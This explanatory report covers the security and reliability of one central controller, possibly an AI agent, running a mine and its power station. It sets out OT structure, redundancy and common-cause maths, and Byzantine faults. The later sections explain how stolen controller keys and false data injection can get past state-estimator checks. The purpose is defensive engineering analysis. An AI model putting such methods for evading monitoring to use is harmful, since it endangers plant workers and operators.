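# Running power generation and mining through one automated controller: security weaknesses, isolation and redundant control

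## How power stations and mines are controlled, and what a single controller means

Power stations and mines run on operational technology (OT), the computers, networks and devices that monitor and drive physical equipment, as opposed to the office IT that handles mail and payroll. Most of these devices do one small job each, such as holding a boiler's pressure steady or keeping a mine from flooding. Higher-level software sets their targets, and an owner can let one such system command a whole power station, a whole mine, or both. This has advantages, but it also means that one fault can stop a lot of equipment, and that an intruder who takes over the central system, or feeds it false information, can do whatever a trusted operator could do. A "central controller" is any single device, program, account, control room or AI agent that controls several plants or processes.

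The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from NIST, the US standards institute, puts the working life of OT components at 10 to 15 years and sometimes longer, against three to five for office equipment. Operators often cannot reboot a computer while the process it controls is running, and they have to plan outages days or weeks ahead, so security patches come late or, on old operating systems, never. Isolation used to make up for some of this, because older systems stood alone and used their makers' private protocols. Newer ones are largely ordinary computers on ordinary networks and are much less isolated from the outside world.

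### From the screen to the pump and back

Suppose an operator wants to lower the water in a mine's sump, the pit where groundwater collects. She changes the target level from 2.0 metres to 1.5 on a human-machine interface, a screen that shows a diagram of the plant with live readings. The screen is part of a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system, the software operators use to monitor and command many local controllers. A SCADA server in the control room stores the new target, or set point, and sends it by cable or radio to a programmable logic controller (PLC) beside the pump.

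A PLC is a rugged computer that reads sensors and drives valves, motors or breakers. This one compares the level gauge's reading with the set point and closes the breaker that feeds the pump motor. The pump lowers the water until the gauge reads 1.5 metres, and the PLC then opens the breaker. The operator changed only the set point, and the PLC switched the pump on. Engineers call this arrangement a control loop. The sensor measures the physical process, the controller uses that measurement to drive an actuator, and the actuator changes the process, which the sensor then measures again.

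The measurement returns by a slower route. The SCADA server polls its field devices, requesting their latest readings at fixed intervals, and NIST gives 5 and 60 seconds as examples. An operator on the slower cycle may be looking at a water level that is a minute old, although alarms can arrive without waiting for the next poll. All her information about the sump passes through the gauge, the PLC, the network and the server, and a false number introduced at any of those points looks the same on her screen as a true one.

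Local controllers can often keep a plant running when the link to the centre fails, at least where the plant needs no fuel deliveries from a neighbour. On 29 December 2025 attackers damaged control equipment at at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms. According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, one of Poland's national incident response teams, the grid companies lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating.

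Power stations usually use a distributed control system (DCS), which is closely related to SCADA but controls equipment in one location. A DCS spreads the control loops over many local controllers so that one fault has less effect on the rest, but a central supervisory loop still sends them their set points. The DCS also exchanges data with the grid's SCADA system to match output to demand. NIST gives a hypothetical example of how a failure could spread over that connection, even without an attacker. A microwave network fails, and the grid's operators lose monitoring and control. A large generating unit then goes offline, a substation loses power, and the imbalance leads to a blackout that affects oil and gas production and water treatment.

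### The Purdue levels

Engineers sort all this equipment with the Purdue model, which divides an industrial enterprise into layers. Theodore J. Williams and a consortium of companies and Purdue University developed it in the early 1990s, according to PERA's *What is the Purdue Model?*, as one part of a larger method for planning whole enterprises. The International Society of Automation (ISA) believes most automation professionals know only the layers of that method. ISA's standards on business integration and on control-system security both use the layers.

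The table follows joint guidance on AI in OT by CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian government cybersecurity agencies. The right-hand column adds examples from a mine with its own power station. (PERA draws the bottom boundary a little differently, with the physical process at level 0 and sensing devices at level 1.)

| Level | What sits there | Examples at a mine and power station |
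|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, actuators and other field devices | Sump gauge, pump motor, breaker |
| 1 | Local controllers, such as PLCs | The PLC beside the pump |
| 2 | Supervision of one process or line: SCADA, DCS, operator screens | The boiler desk, the fan screen |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site, and databases of past readings | Matching coal deliveries to generation |
| 4 and 5 | Business and corporate networks | Coal sales, payroll, head office |

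The sump command went from level 2 to level 0 within one process. A central controller for both mine and station belongs at level 3 by its function, but its commands reach level 0 in many processes at once. That reach makes it valuable to both owners and intruders.

The same guidance describes where AI fits in these levels. Predictive models, which learn from plant data to flag problems such as a failing bearing, typically work at levels 0 to 3. Large language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, possibly on data that the owner has exported from the OT network, and the agencies advise almost categorically against letting them make safety decisions. An AI agent is software that takes actions as well as giving advice. An owner who let an agent built on a language model dispatch generating units would depart from this typical use.

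### Safety systems that stand apart

The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) observes that designers normally aim everyday process control at flexible operation and maximum output rather than at preventing accidents, and that its failure can often lead to accidents. A separate safety instrumented system is meant to prevent such accidents. Its own sensors, logic and actuators bring the process to a safe state when a reading passes a set limit. In a boiler, the everyday controls hold the pressure near its set point. The safety system has its own pressure gauge, logic unit and fuel valve, and its only function is to cut the fuel when the pressure goes too high. Sending a dangerous set point to the everyday controls does not change the pressure limit in the safety system.

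All of this depends on the control and safety systems being separate. NIST says engineers used to leave them unconnected, but some modern products combine them, in some cases in one device from one vendor. These products must still meet the same safety standard, IEC 61511, and operators benefit from seeing safety data on their normal screens. However, an intruder in the control system may have a shorter path to the safety system, the last line of defence.

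Mines have long used a simpler form of the idea. Under the US rule reproduced in FindLaw's *Methane monitors*, the gas detector on a mining machine must give a warning at 1.0 percent methane and cut the machine's power at 2.0 percent. It must also cut the power when the detector itself is not working properly. None of this requires a message to a control room.

The safe state for that machine is "stopped", but for the main fan it is "running". US rules, as FindLaw gives them, require main mine fans to run continuously, with exceptions such as tests and maintenance. If a fan stops and no backup keeps the air moving, eCFR's *Main mine fan stoppage with persons underground* requires crews to switch off the machines in the working sections and leave those sections. If ventilation is not back within 15 minutes, everyone must leave the mine and the underground power must go off, except for circuits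 that help people get out through areas where methane is unlikely to collect.

Where a mine relies on a fan monitoring system, the eCFR requires a trained person to review its data at least once each day and test the system at least every seven days. The suggested readings are pressure, bearing temperature, speed, vibration, voltage and current. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Surface mine fans* adds a fail-safe alarm with at least two independent methods of monitoring the fan, each able to set it off. A central controller that runs both conveyors and fans can't use one emergency command for everything, because stopping the conveyors is right in an emergency but stopping the fans endangers the people who depend on them for air.

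### Five things that can be single

A single point of failure is a component whose loss alone stops the whole system. *Single Point Of Failure*, a dictionary entry from the data storage industry association SNIA, also includes paths. A single point of failure can be a piece of hardware, such as a server, PLC or cable that every command has to pass through, in which case adding a second one fixes the problem.

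A second server makes only the hardware redundant. If both servers run the same software, one bug or malicious update can disable or compromise both. Even servers with different hardware and software share a weakness if they accept the same administrator password, because anyone who has it can control both. The control room is a single point of failure when all the operators and their screens are in one building, which can catch fire or lose its network. The final single point of failure is the human dispatcher, optimisation program or AI model that chooses the set points, because a bad choice goes out to every plant even when all the equipment is working properly.

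A company with fifty small power plants may have a separate controller at each one. If all fifty controllers run the same release of the same program, the company has one piece of software. If the maintenance crew uses one password everywhere, it has one credential. It may also have one control room, and one scheduling program that sets the output of all fifty plants. Spreading the plants over a thousand kilometres doesn't change the number of programs, credentials or control rooms.

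The Polish farms come close to this in practice. Every farm had its own firewall and controllers, but CERT Polska reports that companies in the industry commonly reuse accounts and passwords across facilities, so one stolen account could have given access to many of them. Whether it did is uncertain, because the attackers reset the firewalls and complete logs did not survive. Many of the devices behind the firewalls also accepted their default passwords. Where the operator-screen computer had a different administrator password from the usual one, the attackers tried to break it, failed, and left the computer undamaged. The password is the difference that CERT Polska records, but this involved only a few machines and was not a controlled comparison.

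A stolen password doesn't fit the ordinary definition of a single point of failure well, because no component has been lost or stopped working. NIST notes that designers usually build plenty of redundancy (more than one component able to do the same job) into SCADA systems, but that this may not be enough against a malicious attack. A standby server takes over when the main server fails, but not when the main server is working normally under an intruder's control. Even against accidents, spares help less than their number suggests if they are open to common-cause failure, in which several components fail from one shared cause. The supplier can be such a cause, and CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, tells its system owners to check high-impact systems for dependence on a single vendor as well as single points of failure.

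### An invented mine and power station

The example site is hypothetical and serves to put numbers on the argument. An underground coal mine feeds a power station with three generating units of 20 MW each, and the station powers the mine. The site uses 45 MW, of which ventilation and pumping need 8 MW. The coal in stock would last two days at the normal rate of burning. One central controller dispatches the units (sets how much each one generates) and runs the conveyors, fans, pumps and driverless trucks. Unless an example states otherwise, no outside grid can supply the site.

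With all three units running, the station can produce 60 MW, 15 MW more than the site's 45 MW load. If one unit fails, 40 MW remains and the site must switch off 5 MW of equipment. If two fail, the remaining 20 MW still covers the fans and pumps, provided that the controller sheds the right loads. The coal in stock can supply 45 MW for 48 hours, or 2,160 MWh. If the site ran only ventilation and pumping, the same coal would last at most 270 hours, a little over eleven days. The actual time would be shorter because the station's own machinery also needs power and a lightly loaded unit burns more coal per megawatt-hour.

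The mine needs power and the station needs coal, so losing either supply eventually stops both, but one failure acts much faster than the other. If the conveyors stop, the station can run for two days. If the station stops, the mine's fans stop too, and under the US rule the evacuation of the whole mine begins 15 minutes later. Restarting the mine is also slow. Once everyone has left, examiners may enter only after the fan has run for at least 15 minutes. Other people may not return, and underground power may not be restored, until the examiners have found the area safe, so the mine produces no coal in the meantime.

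*Ventilation system shutdown after loss of power*, an undated trade report by Caruana, describes a mine in New South Wales where a power failure stopped a gas plant and the fan on one ventilation shaft. The fan on another shaft was not fully independent of the first, and it shut down automatically because the first had stopped. The workers withdrew to the surface.

The closest counterpart to the invented site as a whole is Huaneng Yimin Coal and Electricity in Inner Mongolia, whose open-pit mine put 100 driverless electric trucks into service in May 2025. Mining Technology reports that each truck has five cameras and that a cloud service uses their images to navigate the pit. Huawei, which developed the service with partners, says the trucks carry 90 tonnes at up to 50 km/h, so a bad instruction from the shared software could misdirect heavy, fast-moving vehicles. The invented site's single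 controller also runs the generating units and the fans that people underground depend on.

Owners have good reasons to centralise control, including coordination, safety and cost. Coordination is the strongest reason at a site like this one. When a generating unit fails and 5 MW of load must be shed, a controller with authority over both the power station and the mine can slow the conveyors within seconds, while operators in two separate control rooms would have to telephone each other. NIST notes that people cannot always meet the timing that a process demands, and that central supervision gives operators a view of the entire system. Huawei's *North China's Yimin Mine deploys world's first fleet of 100 5G-A connected* (2025) presents the mine's driverless trucks as an answer to hazardous work in extreme cold and dust, and each one does remove a driver from the pit. The Yimin mine's director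 told China Daily (2025) that each truck reaches 120 percent of the transport efficiency of manual operation. This is the owner's own figure and has no independent measurement behind it, but even an inexact figure helps explain why owners buy such systems. Field surveys would be needed to show how many owners have put everything under one controller.

### What kinds of evidence there are

Theory can partly answer whether those gains are worth the exposure. Given a failure rate for each controller and the share of failures that affect both at once, anyone can calculate how much a second controller helps, but the calculation doesn't provide those rates for a real plant. Controlled experiments can show causes because the researcher changes one thing and keeps the rest the same. For instance, several teams might write the same program separately, or an AI model might run a simulated plant with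 and without an attacker. However, results from a test rig may not apply to a real coal mine.

Case reports of attacks and accidents show what can happen, but they are a poor guide to how often, because few attacks on OT become public and intruders sometimes destroy the records, as they did in Poland. Surveys and field measurements provide some of the missing counts, but only for owners who answer and devices that a scan can reach. Engineering standards and mine regulations record much experience of what to separate and what to duplicate. For many practical questions they are the best source, though they seldom compare sites that followed them with sites that did not.

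## What reliability theory says about one controller and several

Engineers use reliability theory to calculate how often a system fails from how often its parts fail. The main quantity here is unavailability, written q, the fraction of time that a component cannot do its job. A controller that breaks down once a year and takes 8.8 hours to repair has a q of about 0.001, because a year has 8,760 hours. One that breaks down every ten years and takes three and a half days to repair has roughly the same q, though the difference between the two would matter a great deal in a mine with people underground. The examples below use q = 0.001, a round number rather than a measurement.

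### Pairs, chains and votes

Suppose each controller is down for a fraction q of the time, and a second takes over immediately whenever the first fails. If they fail independently, so that a failure in one doesn't change the chance of a failure in the other, both are down together for a fraction q² of the time. With q = 0.001, that is one millionth of the time, or 32 seconds a year, compared with 8.8 hours for a single controller.

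In a series system, every part must work, so each added part increases unavailability rather than reducing it. A command from the centre may need a server, a network link and a PLC, and it gets through only when all three are up. With n such parts, the unavailability is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, or roughly nq when q is small, so this chain is down for about 26 hours a year.

A duplicated pair protects only against controllers that stop. A faulty controller may keep running and send wrong set points, and if the pumps act on commands from either controller, a fault in one is enough to do damage. If q is the fraction of time that a controller gives wrong output, the pair gives wrong output for 2q − q² of the time, almost twice as often as a single controller.

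Voting among three controllers deals with this. Each works out the same command, and the plant follows any two that agree. Voting fails when at least two controllers have failed. There are three ways for exactly two to fail, each with probability q²(1 − q), and all three fail together with probability q³. The total is 3q²(1 − q) + q³ = 3q² − 2q³, or 95 seconds a year. That is about three times the pair's 32 seconds, but it lets the plant overrule one wrong controller. IEC (1997), the international standards body for electrical equipment, warned in a draft of its safety standard IEC 61508-6 that if nobody repairs the first failure, two failed controllers could outvote the good one.

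### Failures that hit every copy

All these figures except the series one improve on a single controller only because the copies are assumed to fail independently, but real copies usually share a program, a supplier, a room and a maintenance crew. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015), a study from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, explains common-cause failure as a root cause plus a coupling factor. For example, if one technician calibrates every level gauge on a tank and makes the same mistake on each, the mistake is the root cause and the shared technician is the coupling factor.

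The beta-factor model is the simplest way to put this into the sums. It assumes that a share β of each controller's failures hits all the copies at once and that the rest are independent. A pair is then down for approximately

βq + ((1 − β)q)²

of the time. With β = 0.05 the common-cause term is 0.00005, or 26 minutes a year, and the independent term adds only 28 seconds.

| Arrangement | Downtime a year, independent failures | Downtime a year, β = 0.05 |
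|---|---|---|
| One controller | 8.8 hours | 8.8 hours |
| Two, either is enough | 32 seconds | 27 minutes |
| Three, any one is enough | 0.03 seconds | 26 minutes |
| Three, two must agree | 95 seconds | 28 minutes |

Duplication is still worthwhile, since 27 minutes is far better than 8.8 hours. But no number of copies can improve on one controller by more than a factor of 1/β, which is 20 here, and two controllers already achieve almost all of that improvement. A third saves less than half a minute a year. Once there are two, the owner gains more by reducing β, for instance by using different designs or different maintenance crews, than by adding identical controllers.

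The gain from a third copy is tiny partly because the model assumes that a common cause never hits two copies and spares the third. IEC's draft acknowledges that this is a simplification. SINTEF's *Use of the PDS method for railway applications* describes an alternative that adds a correction factor for each voting arrangement. Nuclear records suggest that the correction matters. *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* (Ma, Atwood and Schroeder, 2021) reviewed estimates for the US nuclear regulator based on data from 1995 to 2005. In groups of three components, 1.3 percent of failure events hit two of them and only 0.6 percent hit all three. If those proportions held for controllers with q = 0.001, a third copy would cut downtime from about 19 minutes a year to 9.

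That gain probably doesn't carry over to controllers that run the same program. Worn valves rarely all stick on the same day, but a bug triggered by a particular input will show up in every copy that receives that input. The pessimistic beta-factor assumption is therefore arguably better for identical software. Whether separately written programs do better is an experimental question, discussed in a later section.

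Some shared failures should not go into β at all. Hauge and colleagues describe a shutdown during a fire in which several emergency valves closed too slowly. The valves were separate, but one hydraulic unit powered them all, and a recent overhaul had probably left air in its lines. Hauge and colleagues say analysts should ideally model such a unit as a component in its own right. The unit is in series with every valve, just as a central controller that sends set points to fifty separate PLCs is in series with every PLC.

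### How large β is

IEC's draft sets β with a checklist. The designer scores points for measures such as routing cables separately, building the copies on different technologies and having different people maintain them at different times. The total gives a β between 0.5 and 5 percent for the logic and between 1 and 10 percent for sensors and actuators. According to the draft, no data existed to calibrate the method, so the values are based on engineering judgement. Hauge and colleagues report the same ranges for the 2010 edition. They also complain that a real improvement in separation may not change β.

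The study's own figures come from about 12,000 maintenance notifications at six Norwegian petroleum facilities. They suggest a β of 11 to 20 percent, depending on the equipment, compared with the 5 to 7 percent assumed in an industry handbook. The study covers valves, detectors and measuring instruments. It leaves out logic units, the parts most like a controller, because the facilities had not labelled them well enough to count their failures.

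Even with good records, the estimate of β depends on how one counts. Among 346 level gauges, the researchers found 54 dangerous failures that no automatic check had caught. Thirteen of these came from three common-cause events, which hit nine, two and two gauges. Dividing 13 by 54 gives a β of 24 percent. Treating every event as if it had hit exactly two gauges gives 13 percent, and a method that allows for the size of each group gives 18 percent. Counting is harder still because, as Rausand and Lundteigen point out in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, there is no agreed definition of common-cause failure after almost fifty years of study.

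The nuclear estimates are lower. Ma and colleagues report that in pairs of components, between 1.7 and 4.7 percent of failure events hit both, with the highest figure coming from the oldest data. Because β is a share of failed components rather than events, and an event that hits both members of a pair involves two failed components, these figures correspond to a β of roughly 3.4 to 9 percent.

The table shows what each range would mean for a pair of controllers with q = 0.001. The last row is for an older scoring method, based on expert judgement, that Hauge and colleagues describe.

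| Basis for β | β | Downtime of a pair in a year |
|---|---|---|
| IEC, logic | 0.5–5% | 3–27 minutes |
| IEC, sensors and actuators | 1–10% | 6–53 minutes |
| Ma and colleagues, nuclear components, adjusted | 3.4–9% | 19–48 minutes |
| Hauge and colleagues, petroleum field data | 11–20% | 58–105 minutes |
| Humphreys' method (1987) | 0.01–30% | 35 seconds to 158 minutes |

So 5 percent is a defensible value for a worked example, but it is not a measurement of industrial controllers. The nuclear data won't supply one soon. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) covers components from pumps and valves to diesel generators and batteries, but not programmable controllers.

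### Redundancy and partition

Redundancy gives several controllers the same job, while partition gives each controller a separate job so that a failure disables only one part of the plant. People often confuse the two because both involve buying more controllers.

Three generating units could each have their own controller, or one controller could run all three. Suppose each controller has a 0.1 probability of failing in a given year, independently of the others, and that its failure stops every unit it runs.

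| Result over a year | Three separate controllers | One shared controller |
|---|---|---|
| No unit stops | 0.729 | 0.9 |
| One unit stops | 0.243 | 0 |
| Two units stop | 0.027 | 0 |
| All three stop | 0.001 | 0.1 |

With three separate controllers, the chance of losing at least one unit in a year is 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, compared with 0.1 for a single shared controller. The chance of losing all three is 0.1³ = 0.001, a hundred times lower than with a shared controller. The chance that all three are down at once is lower still if repairs take days, because three failures in one year would seldom overlap. The expected share of units lost is one tenth either way.

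The better arrangement therefore depends on how bad a total loss is. If losing one unit costs c, losing two costs 2c and losing all three costs C, the separate controllers have an expected cost of 0.297c + 0.001C and the shared one 0.1C. These are equal when C is 3c. Above that, separate controllers have the lower expected cost, but C needs to be well above 3c to justify the extra equipment and the lost coordination.

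At the example site, C is far above 3c. Losing one unit means shedding 5 MW of the 45 MW load, and losing two means shedding 25 MW, but either way the fans and pumps keep running. Losing all three stops the fans and forces the mine to evacuate. Separate unit controllers cut the chance of losing all three from 0.1 to 0.001 a year. Even if all the failures in a year overlapped, the expected shortfall would also drop, from 4.5 MW to 1.9 MW, because the 15 MW of spare capacity absorbs most of a single failure. The drawback is that the site sheds some load in about one year in four, whereas a single controller would cause a complete blackout in one year in ten.

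The site could also be divided by function, with one controller for the station, one for the conveyors and one for the fans and pumps, but this does less to protect the people underground. The fans need the station's power, so they stop if either the station's controller or their own fails. The chance of that is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 a year, compared with 0.1 when one controller runs everything. Separating the fans helps only if they keep running when their controller fails or have another source of power. Separating the conveyors helps more, because the coal in stock gives engineers two days to repair the conveyor controller before the station runs short.

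Partitioned controllers can also fail from a common cause. If 5 percent of failures hit all three unit controllers together, the chance of losing all three rises from 0.001 to about 0.006, which is still about a seventeenth of the shared controller's 0.1.

### Why an attacker breaks the model

Both q and β describe accidental failures. An attacker chooses which component fails and when, and can repeat whatever worked the first time. This invalidates the step from q to q², which assumes that the copies fail independently.

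Let a be the chance that an attacker breaks into one controller in a year, and let c (here a probability, not a cost) be the chance that the same method then works on its backup. The chance of losing both is a × c. If the two break-ins were independent, c would equal a, so with a at 0.01 both controllers would be lost about once in 10,000 years. If both run the same software and accept the same password, c is close to 1 and both are lost about once in 100 years, as often as a single controller would be. In effect, β has risen from 0.05 to nearly 1. Replacing the controllers with fresh copies of the same software does not remove the weakness that let the attacker in.

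Diversity is meant to reduce c, though there are no field data to estimate its value. At the Polish wind and solar farms, the attackers failed to damage the few operator-screen computers that had a different administrator password, which hints that diversity can help.

The 32 seconds a year for an independent pair is the overlap between two random outages, but an intruder can choose to strike while one controller is down for planned maintenance. At the example site, an intruder who waited until one generating unit was out for overhaul would need to take over two unit controllers instead of three.

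Downtime also fails to capture much of what an attacker might do, because a hijacked controller that still runs and responds counts as available. If the plant accepts commands from either of two controllers, an intruder needs to break into only one. With a = 0.01 for each and independent break-ins, the chance that an intruder gets into at least one is almost 2 percent, so the duplicate that protects against breakdowns makes sabotage easier. Partition protects better here, because breaking into one unit's controller gives control of only that unit, provided that the same password doesn't open the others.

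The standard was written to describe hardware failures, so none of this is a fault in it. In IEC's 1997 checklist, testing against environmental influences carries the largest score. The checklist includes a question about whether the cabinets are locked but none about passwords or remote access. A designer could therefore get the lowest β for two controllers that share an administrator account.

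### Byzantine faults and the single voter

A hijacked controller can also send conflicting values to different parts of the plant. For instance, it can signal to the station that the conveyors are running while signalling to the conveyors that the station has requested a stop. Computer scientists call this a Byzantine fault, after the puzzle in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982). A commander sends an order to his lieutenants by messenger, but some of the officers, possibly including the commander, may be traitors. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent.

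Three officers cannot guarantee this if one is a traitor. Suppose the commander tells Lieutenant 1 to attack, and Lieutenant 2 reports that he was told to retreat. If Lieutenant 2 is lying, the commander is loyal and Lieutenant 1 has to attack. But the commander may instead be the traitor and may have sent two different orders. Lieutenant 1 sees the same messages in both cases, so he has to attack in both. By the same reasoning, a loyal Lieutenant 2 who was told to retreat must retreat, so a traitorous commander can make the two loyal lieutenants do opposite things.

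A fourth officer solves the problem. The commander sends his order, each of the three lieutenants tells the other two what he heard, and each follows the majority. If one lieutenant lies, the other two each have two true reports against one false one. If the commander sends three different orders, all the lieutenants have the same three reports and default to retreating. In general, coping with f traitors takes at least 3f + 1 officers, so two traitors require seven and three require ten.

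The result assumes that every message arrives unaltered, that the receiver knows who sent it, and that he can tell when one is missing. On a real network, detecting a missing message requires a limit on delays and clocks that roughly agree. If the officers can also sign messages in a way that nobody can forge and anyone can check, they can reach agreement with any number of traitors. Lamport and colleagues considered sabotage as well as breakdown, including "a perfectly good processor being operated by a human" who wants to disrupt the system. In that case, they treated the signatures as a problem for cryptography. An intruder who steals the signing keys of healthy controllers can forge their signatures, so the result for signed messages no longer holds.

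The theorem also assumes that no more than f controllers are faulty. Four controllers can tolerate one that is compromised, but if all four run the same vulnerable program, an attack that works on one can compromise them all. The theorem doesn't cover that case, and adding more controllers that run the same program doesn't help.

Three controllers are enough for industrial voting if all three receive the same inputs and a trustworthy voter compares their outputs, because two good controllers can then overrule a bad one. The 3f + 1 requirement applies when the controllers must agree among themselves without such a voter. But the voter is in series with the controllers, so the arrangement fails whenever the voter does. If the voter is unavailable for 0.0001 of the time, a tenth of the figure for a single controller, the arrangement is down for about 54 minutes a year, of which the three controllers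 account for only 95 seconds. An intruder who controls the voter can also ignore the votes.

Lamport and colleagues note that the users of the output can do the voting themselves. At the example site, each pump's PLC could receive three set points and use the middle one. A fault in one voter would then affect only one pump. This applies partition again, at a lower level.

Shared inputs have the same weakness. If three controllers read one sump gauge and it is wrong, they will all agree on a false water level. A solution to the generals' problem can guarantee only that they all use the same number, so an important measurement needs several gauges. The agreement procedure also takes time and adds network traffic, because each order may have to pass through f relays before a controller can act on it. The procedure could be acceptable for a dispatch decision made every few minutes, but it would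 be harder to fit into a fast protective loop.

### Whether extra controllers do harm

Critics of redundancy think the extra equipment causes failures as well as costing money. Normal accidents theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed in the 1980s, holds that some serious accidents are unavoidable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and where trouble spreads too quickly for anyone to intervene. Backups and safety devices add more parts and interactions. For example, a standby controller needs logic to detect when the main one has failed, and that logic can hand over control at the wrong moment or leave both controllers acting as the main one.

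Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, applied this kind of thinking to security. He argued that adding guards at American nuclear sites, as many people wanted after the attacks of September 2001, could reduce security for three reasons. The first is common-mode error, where an added guard defeats the others, for example by being the insider they are supposed to stop. The second is social shirking, where people do their job less carefully because they expect someone else to catch the problem. The third is overcompensation, where an organisation that feels safer takes bigger risks. In a control room, a second controller gives an attacker another way in, operators who trust the backup may check less, and an owner with three controllers may decide to run the mine with fewer people.

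*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a simple security system as its guard force grew, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including common-mode error. This shows that the argument is coherent, but it is weaker evidence that the effects are common, because the model was built from the hypotheses being tested.

Bunn replied in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*. He accepted the mechanisms, added others, and cited interviews suggesting that such effects had occurred at some American nuclear plants. But he thought the arguments proved only that the size of a guard force needs careful thought, not that more guards would bring no substantial benefit.

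For controllers, part of this disagreement depends on how much downtime each extra copy prevents. With q = 0.001 and β = 0.05, a second controller saves 8.3 hours a year. The changeover logic would have to be very unreliable to cause that much downtime, so the case for a pair as protection against ordinary breakdowns is strong. The case for a third copy is much weaker. It saves 28 seconds a year in the beta-factor model and about nine minutes on the nuclear figures, so added complexity that caused ten minutes of downtime a year would cancel the benefit. Diversity also has a drawback. Hauge and colleagues warn that technicians who look after many kinds of device become less familiar with each one and may make more mistakes.

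## Why a central controller has the powers of an insider

In security, an insider is anyone with authorised access to something valuable, whether or not they are an employee. Gardner, Horneman and colleagues (2021), of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, define insider threat as the potential for an individual who "has or had authorized access" to an organisation's critical assets to use it in a way that could harm the organisation. The harm can be deliberate or accidental, so the definition covers a technician who types the wrong set point. It also covers someone who has left the job, like the man who sabotaged the sewage system at Maroochy, Australia, in 2000.

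The institute's collection of more than 3,000 cases involves only people, but computer security uses a broader term, "principal". Saltzer and Schroeder used it in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) for any entity to which a computer system grants permissions. A central controller is a principal, and it usually has more permissions than anyone on the staff. At the example site, a fan engineer may command the fans and a dispatcher may command the generating units, but the controller commands both, along with the conveyors, pumps and trucks.

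A central controller has permanent permission to command the equipment. The PLC beside a sump pump can check who sent a new water-level set point but not the reason for the change, so the check doesn't help when an attacker sends the command through the central controller itself. The controller also holds detailed knowledge of the process, such as equipment limits and past readings. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that collecting this data in one place lets an attacker plan a more targeted attack on the machinery. The controller often supplies the operators' screens as well, so whoever controls it can issue a harmful command and hide the result.

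Local safety systems restrict this power only when a reading goes out of range. Suppose the controller sends all three generating units an orderly shutdown command. Pressures and temperatures stay within range, and "stopped" is the safe state for a boiler, so the boilers' safety systems do nothing. The mine's fans then lose power and everyone has to leave. Every local device has worked correctly. The command was wrong only because of its effect on the mine, which the boilers' safety systems don't monitor.

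### A stolen identity

The simplest way to get these powers is to steal the password or digital key the controller uses to identify itself. Reused passwords may have made this easier at some of the Polish wind and solar farms. Six national cybersecurity agencies describe the same weakness in AI agents. According to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), attackers can steal an agent's keys when organisations never change them, share them between agents or protect them poorly.

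The local equipment at the example site would accept any command in the normal range from an intruder with the controller's key. The logs would look normal too, because they would record the commands as coming from the controller. Detection software may also miss the intruder, because it looks for departures from normal behaviour and a central controller normally sends commands to everything.

A record that the controller cannot change could still reveal the theft. If a separate system stores the operators' requests, an engineer can look for commands that match neither a request nor the generating schedule. A command from an unfamiliar computer is another clue. For sudden damage, a direct alarm is more useful than a log. An independent fan alarm warns the crew underground without going through the controller, even if the control-room screen shows the fans running.

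### False readings that agree with one another

An intruder who cannot issue commands may get the same result by changing the measurements on which the controller bases them. If the sump gauge reads 1.5 metres while the water is rising past 2 metres, a controller that is working correctly will leave the pump off. The PLC accepts this decision as legitimate because it does come from the controller. A second gauge of a different kind, or a person looking into the sump, would reveal the error.

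Power grids have many more meters than they need, and operators use the extra readings to detect bad ones. A program called a state estimator calculates the condition of the grid that best fits all the readings, then checks how far each reading is from that fit. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that an attacker who knows the grid's configuration can add errors that pass this check.

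The problem can arise with only three meters. Suppose the example site's station feeds the site through two metered cables, one carrying 30 MW and the other 15 MW, and a third meter at the station shows the total of 45 MW. If an attacker changes only the first cable's reading to 20 MW, the two cable readings add up to 35 MW, which doesn't match the total. If the attacker also changes the total to 35 MW, the readings match. The controller then calculates that two 20 MW units are enough and stops the third, which leaves 40 MW of capacity for 45 MW of load.

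For a larger grid, let z be the list of readings and x the quantities that the estimator needs to find, known as the state. A matrix H, which depends on the layout of the grid, relates the two:

z = Hx + e

where e stands for small measurement errors. The estimator finds a best fit x̂ and checks the residual, z − Hx̂. If the attacker adds Hc to the readings, for any list of numbers c, the best fit moves to x̂ + c. The new residual is

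(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

which is exactly the old one. A check that passed the true readings will therefore pass the false ones.

The attacker has to know H well enough to calculate the errors and must be able to change every reading that Hc affects. Suppose there are m meters and n state quantities, and the attacker can change only k of the meters. The errors on the other m − k meters must then be zero, which puts m − k conditions on the n numbers in c. A non-zero solution always exists if k is at least m − n + 1. In the three-meter example, m is 3 and n is 2, so any two meters are enough and one is not. In other layouts, fewer than m − n + 1 meters may be enough. Protecting the right meters can rule the attack out.

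The cancellation is exact only when the relation between readings and state is linear. Engineers often approximate power flows with a linear model, but real flows are not linear, so larger errors are harder to hide. The check also covers only the readings that go into it. At the example site, the overloaded generators would slow down, and each one's local speed governor measures that directly, so the attacker would have to falsify the speed readings as well.

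### Requests and text that carry too much authority

A controller can also misuse its powers for someone who lacks them, even when the information it receives is true. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells what he calls a nearly true story about a compiler, a program that translates code, at a company that rented out computer time. The compiler could write to its own directory to record statistics, and users could name a file for its debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, and the billing records were lost.

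The compiler had authority from two sources and no way to specify which it was using. Hardy's solution was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and gives permission to use it. To name the billing file, the user would have had to supply a token for it, and didn't have one.

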